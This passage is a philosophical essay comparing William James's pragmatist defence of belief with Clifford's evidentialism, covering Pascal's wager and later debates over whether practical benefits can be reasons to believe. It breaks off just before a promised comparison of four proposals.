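James reduces religion to two claims: the best things are the eternal ones, and we are better off even now if we believe this. He argues that if religion is true, a sceptic who waits for more evidence loses its benefits as surely as someone who rejects it. He compares the sceptic to a man who keeps putting off proposing to a woman because he isn't perfectly sure she will turn out to be an angel. The man loses her just as he would by marrying someone else.

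The phrase "accept this truth or go without it" makes the option look more forced than it is, because "going without" covers both doubt and disbelief. Any claim becomes forced when phrased this way. James gives "call my theory true or call it false" as an example of an avoidable option, but "accept my theory or go without it" would be unavoidable.

James's better argument is that religion is a forced option "so far as that good goes", because doubters and disbelievers both lose the good that believers gain. This holds only if nobody can gain that good without believing. His example of the reluctant suitor doesn't help here, because the suitor has to propose but can do so with serious doubts about whether the marriage will be happy. Similarly, a person may pray, go to church and hope that God exists while considering the question open. If that is enough for whatever good religion offers, religious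 *belief* is not forced.

James suggests why acting as if one believed might not be enough. Most religions he knew describe the universe as personal, and people don't usually reveal themselves to someone who treats them with suspicion. A man who demanded proof of everything his companions told him would make no friends. In the same way, God might withhold the evidence from anyone who refused to show some trust first. Friendly behaviour might replace trust for a while, but people often notice when someone is only acting, and presumably a god would too. Religious belief may therefore be forced, but to show that it is, James would need to know something about what God wants.

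### Believing and acting as if

For James, the test of belief is willingness to act, and full belief means being willing to act irrevocably. He therefore rejects the idea that a person can act on a religion while remaining neutral about it, and he argues that people who forbid us to believe a religion also forbid us to live by it. He thinks doubt shows in action too. If he doubts that a room is getting cold, he leaves the windows open, and if he doubts that his house needs insuring, he leaves it uninsured.

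Insurance is an awkward example for James, because most people who insure a house against fire don't believe it will burn down. Suppose the owner of a $300,000 house puts the chance of losing it this year at 1 in 500. Her expected loss is $600, so a policy costing $500 is worth buying. She doubts there will be a fire, but she doesn't act as though there won't be one. James also says that a man who won't bale a leaking boat because he doubts it will work is helping to sink it. But the man can bale without believing the boat will stay afloat. These cases show that it is often right to act before the evidence is in, but not that it is right to believe before then.

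Some of what James calls faith is only a willingness to act on an idea, which doesn't require believing it. In 1880 he equates faith with a working hypothesis, and gives the example of a chemist who suspects that some wallpaper contains arsenic and has enough faith in the idea to test it. The chemist could do that at a credence of 0.1. In 1895 James says that trusting our religious demands means, first of all, acting as if the unseen world were real. That is much easier to defend than believing in it, and is close to the attitude that Lynch and other philosophers call acceptance.

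To defend belief itself, James needs cases in which acting as if a claim were true isn't enough. The climber is his best candidate, because a man who only pretends to be confident may still tremble. Some scientists may be another, since Jackman points out that James thought they could not work hard on a theory for years without believing it before the evidence came in. A critic may call this a weakness in the scientists. Jackman replies on James's behalf that if people do have this weakness, sensible rules for inquiry should allow for it.

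### Whether any attractive creed would do

Critics often complain that "The Will to Believe" allows people to believe whatever they like. James expected this complaint and quoted a schoolboy who defined faith as believing "something that you know ain't true". His conditions exclude that kind of faith, because a question isn't open to someone who knows the answer. He also doubted that anyone could believe this way, since a man with two dollar bills in his pocket can't make himself believe that he has a hundred dollars.

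James's requirement that an option be live excludes less than it seems to, because whether an option is live depends on the person. The Mahdi's claims were dead for James's audience but live for many people elsewhere. James says that when a hypothesis is dead for someone, earlier wishes, fears and loyalties have usually made it so. By the same reasoning, a wish could make a hypothesis live. A man might take a creed seriously only because he wants it to be true, and then claim the right to believe it because of that same desire.

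James largely accepts this. He thinks people with different temperaments will reach different beliefs, and that none of them should forbid the others' beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William James*, he later wrote that he should have called the essay "the right to believe". In the preface to his book, he adds that he is defending a person's right to follow "his personal faith at his personal risk". This seems to exclude creeds whose errors harm other people, though the thesis itself has no such condition.

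One of James's arguments would justify belief in more cases. He says that a rule of thinking would be irrational if it absolutely prevented him from acknowledging certain truths that were really there. But every cautious rule could keep people from some truths. A rule against believing in undetectable spirits would do so if there were any, and so would a rule against any other creed whose evidence stays hidden, if that creed were true. Whether this makes the rule irrational depends on how many false beliefs it prevents and how bad those would be, which again means weighing R against W.

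James permits us to believe what we need only when intellect can't settle the question, and this is his most restrictive condition. People with a strong wish are poor judges of whether it is met. Thaler's participants trusted a message less when it was unwelcome, even though it carried no information about its source. Someone who discounts unwelcome evidence may honestly think that a question is open when it isn't, and James gives no test that would correct the mistake.

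James recognized the danger, writing in the preface that most people lack "criticism and caution, not faith", and that their main weakness is to believe whatever they vividly imagine, especially if they like it. He says it would be wrong to preach the freedom to believe to a popular crowd. But he was lecturing to university students, and he thought their scientific education had left them too timid to believe anything about religion. This is sensible advice for a lecturer who knows his listeners, but less useful to a reader deciding whether to follow her hopes, because she has to work out for herself whether she is too timid or too credulous.

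### A tie-breaker or a rival to evidence

On a modest reading, James lets our needs settle a question only when the evidence leaves it open. This reading fits "The Sentiment of Rationality", where James writes that if two accounts of the world satisfy logic equally well, the one that appeals more to our active and aesthetic side will "deservedly prevail". Jackman defends a similar view, that the benefits of a belief may be a reason to choose between two beliefs that are already permissible, but can't make a belief permissible. On this view, a timid climber who concluded that he couldn't make the leap would be just as justified as the confident one, though much worse off.

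On a stronger reading, a need can compete with evidence or count as evidence itself. James comes close to this in "Is Life Worth Living?". He argues that scientists felt a need for order in nature before they could prove there was any, and turned out to be right, so the need for an unseen world may likewise be a sign that one exists. But the need is a sign of an unseen world only if people would be more likely to feel it if that world existed than if it didn't. The history of science doesn't show this. Scientists confirmed their hopes of order by testing particular laws, and many other hopes failed, such as the alchemists' hope of turning lead into gold.

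Some philosophers think James never meant to go beyond the evidence and only wanted a wider idea of what evidence is. Jackman's *Was William James an Evidentialist?* (2022) names Cheryl Misak as one of them. In *James on religious experience* (2017), Misak agrees that the way a belief works out in people's lives can be evidence, but only about whether the belief is good for them. It can't show that God exists. She cites the philosopher Frank Ramsey's example of a man who believes in hell and behaves accordingly. If hell exists, his belief may save him from it, and if it doesn't, he has missed some pleasures for nothing. The belief may have other effects on him and on other people, but none of them bears on whether hell exists.

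James seems to have moved further towards the stronger reading as he grew older. Misak quotes lectures from 1908 in which James describes a "faith-ladder". A person begins by thinking that some view of the world might be true, goes on to think that it would be well if it were true, and ends by treating it as if it were true. This is a good description of how a hope can turn into a conviction, but it does not justify the last step, because the fact that something would be good is not a reason to think it is true.

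The stronger reading also conflicts with what James said in 1880 about the stars. If God exists whatever anyone believes, then God's existence belongs to M, and James thought preferences could only cloud judgement about M. He could avoid the conflict if human faith helped sustain God, but he offered that only as a possibility.

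## The case that only evidence should decide belief

Evidentialism is the view that only evidence bearing on a claim's truth can justify believing it. James wrote "The Will to Believe" against Clifford's version, but the view is older than both men. John Locke held in 1690 that people should believe a thing exactly as firmly as their evidence supports it, at least on important questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his remark that someone who believes without a reason "may be in love with his own Fancies". Locke thought such a person also disobeys God, who gave people the faculty of reason to keep them from error.

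By Locke's rule, Anna should be about a quarter sure that she is pregnant, however much she hopes to be. The rule covers her credence, but not how high it must be before she believes outright. Clifford's rule against believing on insufficient evidence is about outright belief.

### The shipowner

Clifford presented "The Ethics of Belief" to the Metaphysical Society in 1876 and published a different version the next year (Bivona, *On W. K. Clifford and 'The Ethics of Belief,' 11 April 1876*). The essay opens with a shipowner who is about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship that was not well built and has often needed repairs. He doubts that it is seaworthy, and his doubts make him unhappy because an overhaul would cost a great deal. He tells himself that the ship has come home safely from many voyages and will do so again. He trusts Providence to look after the families on board, and puts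 aside his suspicions about the builders. By the time the ship sails, he sincerely believes that it is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

Clifford holds the shipowner guilty of the passengers' deaths. He argues that the owner's sincerity is no excuse, because the owner formed his belief by stifling his doubts instead of investigating them.

Clifford then changes the ending so that the ship is sound after all, and makes this voyage and many more. Clifford thinks the owner is exactly as guilty as before, and has only escaped being found out, because his guilt depends on how he got his belief and not on whether it was true.

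The second ending shows that the owner's guilt doesn't depend on luck. It doesn't show that the belief itself was wrong, because his guilt could come from gambling with other people's lives. The Spectator complained in January 1877 that the case was hardly a fair illustration of the wickedness of credulity. The case does involve more than credulity, including the money he saved and his duty to the passengers.

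Clifford foresaw part of this objection, that the owner's only fault was to let the ship sail, since he could have been certain she was sound and still had her examined. Clifford agrees that the owner should have had her examined, but he thinks that a man who already believes an answer, or even wants to, can't investigate as fairly as a man in doubt. The experiments by Edwards and Smith give this some support, since participants worked harder to refute arguments against what they already believed.

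### From harm to a universal rule

Clifford argues that unsupported beliefs do harm in several ways. Beliefs guide action, and even one that has no use today may guide later actions and makes similar beliefs easier to accept. Beliefs also spread from person to person, so his argument covers the villager talking in the alehouse and the mother teaching her children, as well as statesmen and philosophers. And each time a person believes something without enough evidence, he becomes more credulous, which encourages others to lie to him. Clifford compares this to theft, which makes the thief dishonest even if the victim never misses the money.

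From these harms he concludes that believing on insufficient evidence is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone". The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests the following reconstruction:

1. We have an epistemic obligation, meaning one that comes from the pursuit of truth and knowledge, to have sufficient evidence for all our beliefs.
2. We have a moral obligation to meet our epistemic obligations.
3. So we have a moral obligation to have sufficient evidence for all our beliefs.

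Clifford uses these harms to support the second premise, but critics can accept the first premise and still reject the second. His reasons make it plausible that careless belief is usually a bad habit, but they don't establish that every instance does harm. Also, if a belief can be wrong because of its effects, then a belief that saves a climber's life may be right because of its effects. Clifford would then have to weigh the harms against the benefits, and he wants a rule that doesn't allow this.

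### What Clifford counted as enough

The rest of the essay is milder than its slogan, since Clifford doesn't expect people to check everything for themselves. In his discussion of authority, he says he may believe a chemist who tells him how to make a substance, if he knows nothing against the chemist's character or judgement. The chemist could have done the experiment, and others in the field can test the result. Clifford would also believe an Arctic explorer about the depth of the sea at a place the explorer had visited. He wouldn't believe an old whaler who said that the ice was three hundred feet thick all the way to the Pole, because the whaler had no way of finding out.

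Clifford applies the same test to religious teachers. The joy and peace that believers may find in a doctrine are evidence that it is comforting, but not that the teacher knew anything about heaven.

Clifford also allows inferences beyond anyone's experience, if they assume that what we don't know is like what we do know. For example, bright lines in sunlight match those of hydrogen in the laboratory, so we may believe there is hydrogen in the sun. But he never states how probable a claim must be before a person may believe it, as Hall points out in *The Clifford/James Debate*.

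Clifford's most useful concession is that it is often our duty to act on probabilities when the evidence doesn't yet justify belief, because acting is how we get more evidence. Hall takes this as permission to believe what is only probable, but Clifford permits only acting on it. That permission covers James's examples of the leaking boat and the arsenic in the wallpaper, where acting is enough. Clifford's rule even lets James's climber jump, and forbids him only the confidence that might help him make it across.

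### Asking whether to believe

Many later evidentialists have looked for an argument that holds even if unsupported beliefs do no harm. In *A New Argument for Evidentialism*, Shah (2006) accepts that James rebutted Clifford's moral case and offers an argument to replace it.

When someone asks herself whether to believe that it is snowing, she looks out of the window. She settles the question of what to believe by settling a question about the weather. Philosophers call this feature of deliberation transparency. It explains why bribes don't persuade. The philosopher Richard Foley imagines an offer of a million dollars for believing that the earth is flat. The offer might convince a person that the belief would pay, but not that the earth is flat.

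Shah's argument runs:

1. A consideration is a reason for someone to believe a claim only if it could move her to believe it by serving as a premise when she deliberates about whether to believe it.
2. In that deliberation, only considerations that bear on whether the claim is true can move her in this way.
3. So only evidence can be a reason for belief.

Pragmatists, who hold that practical reasons can also help justify a belief, can accept the second premise and reject the first. Foley seems to do this. On his view, the million dollars is a good reason, and our inability to respond to it is just a fact about human psychology.

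Shah replies that reasons are supposed to guide people. It makes sense to tell a man that it would be wonderful if he jumped over the moon, but not that he has a reason to. Shah adds that a pragmatist must explain transparency. His own explanation is that the concept of belief includes the standard that a belief is correct if and only if it is true. Anyone who asks what to believe is already applying that standard. Nothing similar happens when people ask what to imagine or suppose, because those attitudes have no such standard.

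We attend to the truth even when we want something else more, so a pragmatist can't explain this just by saying that we want true beliefs. A husband whose marriage depends on trusting his wife may prefer not to know about her affair, but he still can't settle whether she is faithful by asking which answer would save the marriage.

Shah's claim is compatible with the evidence that wishes influence belief, because it is about what people can *consciously* treat as a reason. It fits Kunda's theory particularly well, since her motivated reasoners would not have to search their memories for respectable evidence if they could cite the wish itself.

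The step from the standard to the conclusion is less secure. A standard of correctness may settle what counts as success without settling what can count as a reason. An answer in a family quiz is correct only if it is true, but a father may have a good reason to give a wrong one so that his daughter wins. Shah could reply that giving an answer is an action, and that the father can't change his mind about the capital of Peru in order to lose. But that reply again relies on transparency, which the standard is supposed to explain. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof (2019), in *The transparent failure of norms*, deny that the standard explains transparency.

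The first premise may also exclude too much. *A new argument for pragmatism?* argues that it causes trouble for evidentialists as well. One possible problem case is a mother so devoted to her son that no evidence could bring her to think him a thief. If a reason must be able to move her to believe, then the stolen watch in his drawer gives her no reason to believe he is one, though most evidentialists would surely want to say that it does.

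### The wrong kind of reason

Pamela Hieronymi's *The Wrong Kind of Reason* (2005) uses a threat where Foley uses a bribe. A woman will be killed unless she gives convincing testimony that the butler committed a crime. She doesn't believe he did it and is a terrible liar, so believing it would save her life, which certainly seems to count in favour of believing it. The fact that the butler wanted revenge also seems to count in favour of believing it, but in a very different way.

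Many philosophers define a reason as a consideration that counts in favour of an action or attitude. Hieronymi thinks this definition blurs the difference, and proposes that a reason is a consideration that bears on a question. The butler's motive bears on whether he did it, while the threat bears on whether it would be good to believe that he did. Her argument can be put like this:

1. The right kind of reason for a belief bears on the question that a person settles in forming that belief.
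2. To form the belief that the butler did it is to settle whether he did it.
3. The threat doesn't bear on whether he did it.
4. So the threat is the wrong kind of reason for believing that he did it.

The threat is the right kind of reason for trying to acquire the belief, rather than for holding it. A witness who finds the threat convincing will conclude that the belief would be good to have, and she may set out to acquire it. If she succeeds, the threat may justify her having done so. Hieronymi compares this to having a reason to fall asleep or fall in love. A person can have excellent grounds for bringing about either one, but she doesn't fall asleep or fall in love simply by finding those grounds convincing.

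An opponent will reject the first premise, arguing that if a lecture's usefulness counts in favour of attending it, a belief's usefulness should count in favour of holding it. Hieronymi answers that belief commits a person in a way that attending a lecture doesn't. If the witness says the butler did it, people can fairly ask her how she knows, and "I would have died otherwise" doesn't answer that question. This describes our practice of asking for justification very well, but it is less clear that it proves the practice right. Hieronymi says that she has only the start of an answer to why the reasons that answer such questions should be the right ones for belief. *Against the New Evidentialists* (2015), which defends pragmatism, expresses doubt that any argument for pragmatism could convince people who already lean towards evidentialism. Arguments for evidentialism may likewise fail to convince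 people who lean towards pragmatism.

Her distinction allows that the benefit of a belief can sometimes be evidence for it. Suppose a politician is interviewing people to run a propaganda campaign, and one candidate makes him *want* to believe that she is the best person for the job. This effect is a sign that the candidate is good at propaganda, so it is the right kind of reason to believe in her ability, even though it is also a fact about his wishes.

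### Facts that nobody needs

A pragmatist could try to absorb evidence into his own theory. Perhaps evidence gives us reasons only because true beliefs help us to get what we want. In that case it would be one practical consideration among others, and comfort could compete with it on equal terms. The philosopher Thomas Kelly attacked this idea in 2003. In outline:

1. If evidence gave people reasons only by serving their goals, they would have no reason to believe well-supported claims that served none of their goals.
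2. People do have reason to believe such claims.
3. So the reasons that evidence gives don't depend on people's goals.

Evidence gives people reason to believe something even when the subject doesn't interest them or the evidence is unwelcome. Suppose a passenger on a train overhears a stranger calling her dog Biscuit. He has no interest in dogs and will never see this one again, but he still has good reason to believe that the dog is called Biscuit, and he would be wrong to conclude that it was called Rex. Similarly, if Ruth's second pregnancy test is clearly positive, she has reason to believe that she is pregnant, however much she would rather not know.

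Some philosophers dispute the second premise by arguing that the passenger does have a relevant goal. Any fact might turn out to be useful, so perhaps he has a general interest in truth. Others appeal to the goals of a community, which needs its members to be reliable sources of information whatever each of them cares about. This view resembles Clifford's idea that belief is common property. It would explain why other people want the passenger to follow his evidence, though perhaps not why he has made a mistake *about the dog* if he doesn't.

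Kelly's conclusion is also narrower than evidentialism. Even if evidence gives us reasons for belief regardless of what we want, our wants could give us further reasons to believe. To rule those out, an evidentialist needs an argument like Shah's or Hieronymi's.

### The patient who would do better to hope

Evidentialism is hardest to defend when a belief does a great deal of good. One example is a cancer patient whose chances improve if she firmly expects to survive. An evidentialist can reply that evidence then partly supports her confidence, because being confident makes her more likely to survive.

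That reply only partly succeeds. Suppose that 30 per cent of patients like her survive if they have no special confidence, and 40 per cent if they are sure they will live. Once she is sure, her evidence supports a credence of 0.4, but not the certainty that helps her. Her confidence beyond 0.4 has to come from the benefit of being sure.

Evidentialists separate the belief from the act of causing it. Kelly (2002), in *The Rationality of Belief and Some Other Propositional Attitudes*, writes that it may be rational to cause oneself to hold an irrational belief. If a pill would make a patient confident, taking it could be an excellent decision, but her confidence would still be unjustified. Kelly's own example is an athlete with overwhelming evidence that she will do badly. Her pessimism is perfectly rational, even though it makes her perform worse.

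Shah grants that the pragmatist "would win hands down" if the question were which beliefs to bring about, because truth isn't always worth more than happiness or virtue. His only objection is that this is a different question from what to believe.

With this distinction, an evidentialist can avoid cruelly advising the patient to refuse the pill. A critic may feel that the patient wanted one answer and got two, that she ought to take the pill and that the belief it gives her will be unjustified. But people accept this sort of split elsewhere. A woman may have good reason to take a sedative that will make her slow and forgetful for a day, and people still regard her forgetfulness as a failure of memory.

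Friendship is harder to divide up like this. *Evidentialism, Transparency, and Commitments* (Piller, 2016) discusses Sarah Stroud's view that a good friend may legitimately treat evidence about a friend's character differently from a stranger. An evidentialist can say that much of what we owe our friends is action: asking for their side of the story, looking harder for an innocent explanation, and defending them to others. A friend also usually has more evidence than a stranger. But if loyalty requires Gordon's parents to believe he is innocent on the same evidence that convinces everyone else of his guilt, then it conflicts with evidentialism.

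### Getting a welcome belief honestly

Sometimes a person can get the belief she wants without breaking any evidentialist rule. In an example Kelly borrows from Richard Feldman, a man who is offered money to believe that his office lights are on can turn them on. A parent who can't sleep until she believes that her child has arrived safely can telephone to check. In both cases the wish prompts the action, and the evidence then produces the belief.

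Kelly notices that a perfectly rational person could systematically investigate further wherever the evidence was unwelcome and leave the question alone wherever it was welcome. Suppose she would like 60 claims to be true. Her credence is 0.6 in 30 of them and 0.4 in the other 30, and she believes a claim when her credence in it is above 0.5. She runs one more test on each of the claims at 0.4, and each test is equally likely to raise her credence to 0.6 or lower it to 0.2.

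| | Welcome claims she can expect to believe | Average credence she can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Before any tests | 30 | 0.5 |
| After testing only the 30 doubtful claims | 45 | 0.5 |
| After testing all 60 | 30 | 0.5 |

The last row assumes that a test on a claim in the first group is equally likely to raise her credence to 0.8 or lower it to 0.4. By choosing what to test, she can expect to believe 50% more welcome claims, even though Bayes' rule means she can't expect her average credence to rise. Each of her credences is still exactly what her evidence supports.

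If evidentialism requires only that beliefs fit present evidence, a person who avoids unwelcome evidence does nothing wrong as long as her beliefs fit the evidence she has. Clifford would disagree. He thought that inquiry into a doctrine is never finally settled, and that a man who purposely avoids books and company that might raise doubts lives "one long sin against mankind". The Stanford Encyclopedia therefore credits him with a second principle, about seeking evidence and staying open to it. Wishes can influence belief in several ways before anyone weighs the evidence, so a rule about present evidence alone would miss much of what goes wrong in motivated reasoning.

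### A belief that harms nobody

Imagine a third version of Clifford's story. The owner retired years ago, and a shipyard has scrapped his ship, which never lost a passenger. He is dying alone, and it comforts him to believe that the ship was always sound. His evidence for this is poor. He will not act on the belief or tell anyone about it, and he has too little time left for it to make him credulous.

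This case involves none of the harms Clifford describes. He could appeal to his remark that a bad action is bad at the time, whatever happens afterwards, but that assumes what he needs to prove. The arguments from transparency and from the wrong kind of reason still apply. The old man's comfort has no bearing on whether the hull was sound, so his belief is as unjustified as it was when he had passengers.

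An evidentialist who relies on the modern arguments can call the old man's belief unjustified without saying that he is doing anything morally wrong. She gives up Clifford's claim that every unsupported belief is a sin, and much of what made his essay famous. She can still condemn the shipowner who sent the emigrants to sea, because he owed them an inspection.

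## The case that benefits can be reasons to believe

Pragmatists think the dying shipowner's comfort can help justify his belief that the ship was sound. The belief comforts him whether or not it is true. Other benefits, such as the payoff from a bet, come only if the belief is true.

### Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal's wager, from his *Pensées*, is about a benefit that depends on the truth of the belief. Pascal doesn't try to show that God exists. He argues that believing in God is the better bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatic Arguments and Belief in God* counts four versions of the argument, and the best known fits in a table:

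| | God exists (probability p) | God does not exist (probability 1 − p) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe | Infinite happiness | Some finite value | Infinite |
| Don't believe | Some finite value | Some finite value | Finite |

Suppose the probability that God exists is one in a million. If heaven were worth a million happy years, that chance of it would be worth one happy year, which may be less than a devout life gives up. But a millionth of an infinite happiness is still infinite, so believing is the better bet at any probability above zero. Pascal has made M, the loss from missing the truth, infinite, so the threshold F/(F + M) falls to zero. Someone could therefore accept a strong argument for atheism and still think it best to believe.

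The usual reply to Pascal is that his table leaves out other possible gods. Suppose there might be a second god who gives infinite happiness to his own followers and nothing to anyone else. Believing in him then has infinite expected value too, even if he is a thousand times less likely than Pascal's God, because a thousandth of infinity is still infinity. If there might also be a god who gives infinite happiness to honest doubters and turns away people who believed for the reward, then doubt has the same infinite expected value as faith.

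This many-gods objection is very damaging because Pascal needs an infinite prize so that small probabilities won't count against belief, but then he can't use probabilities to choose between gods. A defender could tell people to pick the most probable of the infinite prizes. That is sensible, but it adds a new rule to the wager, and people would need evidence about the gods to follow it.

Pascal's wager would not refute evidentialism even if it succeeded. Pascal recommended going to Mass and imitating believers until belief came, and Shah could accept that as good advice about how to act without accepting that benefits are reasons to believe.

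### Beattie's argument from consolation

The Scottish writer James Beattie appealed to emotional need in a 1770 attack on the sceptical philosopher David Hume. He described people in grief, poverty, illness and oppression who had only their trust in Providence to keep them from despair. He accused sceptics of violating the "last refuge of the miserable". The Stanford Encyclopedia reconstructs his argument roughly as follows:

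1. Belief in God greatly consoles some people, who can't find comparable comfort elsewhere.
2. Losing that belief would leave them much worse off.
3. It is wrong to make people worse off without compensating them.
4. Public attacks on religion offer them no sufficient compensation.
5. So public attacks on religion are wrong.

Beattie's believers receive their consolation in this life, whether or not God exists. In Rigoli's model, this consolation is a J, a reward that comes with the belief itself. Beattie's argument therefore doesn't need an infinite reward, and the possibility of rival gods is less of a problem for it. If another religion would console a widow equally well, that casts doubt on his first premise, but her present faith still comforts her just as much.

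Beattie's third premise is too broad. It would make it wrong for a journalist to expose a fraudulent medium whose clients love the messages they think come from their dead. His conclusion is also about what Hume should publish, not what anyone should believe. Applying the argument to a widow who is wondering what to believe requires a further premise, that the comfort that makes it cruel to take away her faith also makes it right for her to have it.

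John Stuart Mill rejected that step, writing that treating consolation as a ground for belief "would sanction half the mischievous illusions recorded in history". This objection is odd from a philosopher who judged actions by the happiness they produce, though Mill could reply that he was counting the unhappiness illusions cause. He did allow people to *hope* for a life after death, if it was possible for all they knew and the hope did some good. Hope might give Beattie's sufferers part of what they need. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, people who pray and live as though a religion were true tend to end up believing it.

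### One standard for beliefs and actions

In *No Exception for Belief* (2017), Susanna Rinard defends a more sweeping pragmatism, arguing that beliefs should meet the same standard as everything else. If it is rational to wear a raincoat exactly when doing so has the highest expected value, the same is true of holding a belief.

In *Equal Treatment for Belief*, Rinard points out that true beliefs usually help people, whether they are finding a shop or choosing an insurance policy. On this view, that benefit is why evidence is normally a reason to believe.

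In one of Rinard's examples, acupuncture relieves a patient's chronic pain, but only while she believes, against the evidence, that the needles clear blocked energy. Kelly and Shah would say that the patient should get herself to believe this, perhaps with a pill, but that she should not believe it. Rinard objects that nobody can follow both pieces of advice, since the patient will have the belief if she takes the pill.

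An evidentialist could say that the patient should *try* to believe but should not actually believe. Rinard answers with a story about two mines, each with hundreds of trapped miners. A billionaire will rescue the miners in each mine only if their captain believes that the number of stars is even. Captain Merriweather tries to believe it, succeeds and saves everyone in the mine. Captain Bellwether tries and fails, and his miners die. If each captain should have tried to believe but should not have believed, then Bellwether did everything right and Merriweather did something wrong, which Rinard thinks is backwards.

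Merriweather is surely the one to admire, but an evidentialist can admire him too. He did something difficult and saved hundreds of lives, and he still doesn't know how many stars there are. Rinard can accept that Merriweather's belief fails an epistemic standard, as long as that standard doesn't separately affect what he should believe overall. So Rinard and the evidentialist disagree about whether a lack of evidence counts against a belief *in itself*, or only because false beliefs tend to do harm.

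Singh, in *Evidentialism Doesn't Make an Exception for Belief*, denies that evidentialists treat belief as a special case. Other attitudes also seem to have their own standards. It is fitting to fear a dangerous bear, even if it attacks only people who are afraid of it. Perhaps evidence matters to belief as danger matters to fear. Rinard prefers to extend her view to the emotions. She suggests that someone who has done wrong should avoid feeling guilty if the guilt would only lead to a depression that helps nobody.

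According to *Against the New Evidentialists*, the charge that benefits are the wrong kind of reason for belief relies on conditions so demanding that benefits couldn't be reasons for *action* either. Rinard also argues that people can believe for reasons other than evidence. A driver who sees a police car slows down to avoid a ticket, and the brake is her means of doing so. Similarly, a man might join a church to keep his family together and be persuaded by what he hears there. Rinard would say that his family is his reason for believing, and the apparent evidence is his means.

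### Benefits alongside evidence

Most pragmatists don't go as far as Rinard. *Banks, Bosses, and Bears* (Leary 2021) distinguishes robust pragmatists such as Rinard, who think only practical reasons have real authority over belief, from pluralists, who think evidence also has its own authority. Suppose a mother learns that her son's fingerprints are on a murder weapon. For a pluralist, the fingerprints are a reason for her to believe he is the murderer, and the suffering the belief would cause her is a reason not to.

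Pluralists can call the mother's suffering the "wrong kind of reason" and still hold that it is a real reason. Leary notes that a pragmatist can agree that evidence alone determines whether a belief is epistemically justified or amounts to knowledge. The mother might then have good reason, all things considered, to hold a belief that is epistemically unjustified. This concession makes pluralism easier to accept, but it also gives evidentialists much of what they wanted.

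Miriam McCormick reaches a similar view by thinking about how people manage their lives as a whole. As Reisner explains in *Pragmatic Reasons for Belief* (2016), McCormick argues that people control their beliefs directly, by considering what is true, and also indirectly, by choosing their habits and company. Evidentialists take the standards for belief from the direct method alone. She sees no principled reason for that, and thinks that calling benefits the wrong kind of reason assumes that the direct method is the one that counts. But McCormick needs to show that belief is different from blood pressure, which people also control indirectly, by exercising and eating well. They have reasons to do those things, and it would be strange to add that they have reasons *for* their blood pressure.

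Andrew Reisner answers the charge by replying to Hieronymi, who holds that a reason for belief must bear on the question the believer settles. Reisner compares this with deciding whether to boil a cabbage. Evidence that a cook will boil it supports a prediction, but it isn't a reason for her to intend to. Her reasons must bear on how she *ought* to answer the question of whether to boil it. If the same is true of belief, an evidentialist still has to show that people ought to answer only by considering the truth. Reisner points out that if a friend asks whether his expensive new painting is tasteful, it may be right to answer with his feelings in mind. This example is weak because it concerns what to tell the friend, and a person can praise the painting while still thinking it hideous.

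Reisner's own argument that there are practical reasons for belief starts with a case in which a demon will do something terrible unless a man holds a certain false belief. Evidentialists usually say that the man has reason to want the belief or to cause himself to have it. Reisner therefore changes the case so that the man already has the belief, doesn't want it, and could not have satisfied the demon by causing himself to have it. The man has prevented the disaster, but an evidentialist can't say that he did, wanted or believed anything he had reason to.

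Reisner thinks only someone already committed to evidentialism could accept this. But if the demon had spared the world because the man had blue eyes, everyone would be grateful for his eyes without thinking he had a reason to have them. Reisner could reply that beliefs, unlike eyes, respond to reasons, but the two sides would then be arguing again about which reasons those are.

### Bribes to believe a falsehood

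If benefits count alongside evidence, a big enough bribe should sometimes outweigh the evidence. In *An Instrumentalist Account of How to Weigh Epistemic and Practical Reasons*, Steglich-Petersen and Skipper imagine a fisherman who has good evidence that the herring will come early this year. A billionaire offers him a million dollars to believe that they will come late. On Steglich-Petersen and Skipper's account, what he has most reason to believe depends on what else matters to him. He may have most reason to believe the falsehood if he is desperate for money, but not if he is determined to become fisherman of the year.

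Now suppose the billionaire wants him to believe something obviously false. Dr. Fisch is watching boats unload herring, so his credence that the herring have arrived is 0.999. The billionaire will pay him B dollars to believe for one day that they haven't, and a harmless pill would give him that belief. If being right is worth V dollars to him that day, and being wrong is worth nothing, the expected values are:

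- believing that the herring have arrived: 0.999V
- believing that they haven't: 0.001V + B

Believing the falsehood is the better option if the bribe, B, is more than 0.998 times V, the value of being right. If a mistake would cost Dr. Fisch a $3,000 catch, the bribe has to be more than $2,994. If he has retired and being right is worth only $4 to him, a $5 bribe is enough.

Steglich-Petersen and Skipper accept that a small benefit can outweigh evidence when the subject hardly matters. They expect this to be rare, because it usually takes effort to believe against the evidence, and one false belief tends to lead to others. These are good reasons to turn down most bribes, but they don't apply to the pill in this example. Rinard would accept the result. If the pill is worth taking for $5, she thinks it makes no sense to recommend the pill and condemn the belief. An evidentialist will take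 the same example as proof that whether to take the pill and whether to hold the belief are different questions.

### Balanced evidence and balanced benefits

Berker (2018), in *A Combinatorial Argument against Practical Reasons for Belief*, considers cases where the reasons on each side are equally strong. Suppose two equally reliable friends count the books in an office, and one reports an odd number and the other an even number. Someone who hears both reports should suspend judgement. But if somebody offers $1,000 for believing "odd" and $1,000 for believing "even", adopting either belief is better than suspending judgement, which earns nothing.

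The arithmetic shows why. Let a true belief score 1 and a false one lose 2, with 0 for suspending judgement:

| | Believe "odd" | Believe "even" | Suspend judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting reports | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| $1,000 for each belief | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |

The friends' reports are about the same fact, so evidence for "odd" is also evidence against "even". If two more friends count the books and disagree, the credence in each answer stays at 0.5 and suspending judgement is still best. The payments don't cancel out in this way. Raising both to a million dollars only makes suspending judgement more expensive.

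Benefits therefore combine like reasons for action. Someone who has equally good reasons to walk home by the river or through the city may take either route. Berker thinks the simplest explanation is that the benefits of a belief *are* reasons for action, specifically reasons to cause oneself to hold the belief.

*Epistemic vs Practical Balancing of Reasons* (2021) rejects the contrast, arguing that practical reasons can also rule out both options, or else evidence never does. A different bribe makes this plausible. Suppose the billionaire pays $1,000 for a true belief about the books but charges $2,000 for a false one. Either belief now has an expected value of −$500, so a person who cares only about money should suspend judgement. The contrast may therefore depend on how the payments are arranged rather than on a deep difference between evidence and benefits. Berker could answer that this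 case mixes evidence with benefits, because the money favours suspending judgement only when the evidence is balanced.

### Ways of combining them

Pragmatists disagree about how to reach a verdict when evidence and benefits conflict. Here is what four proposals imply for the retired Dr. Fisch:

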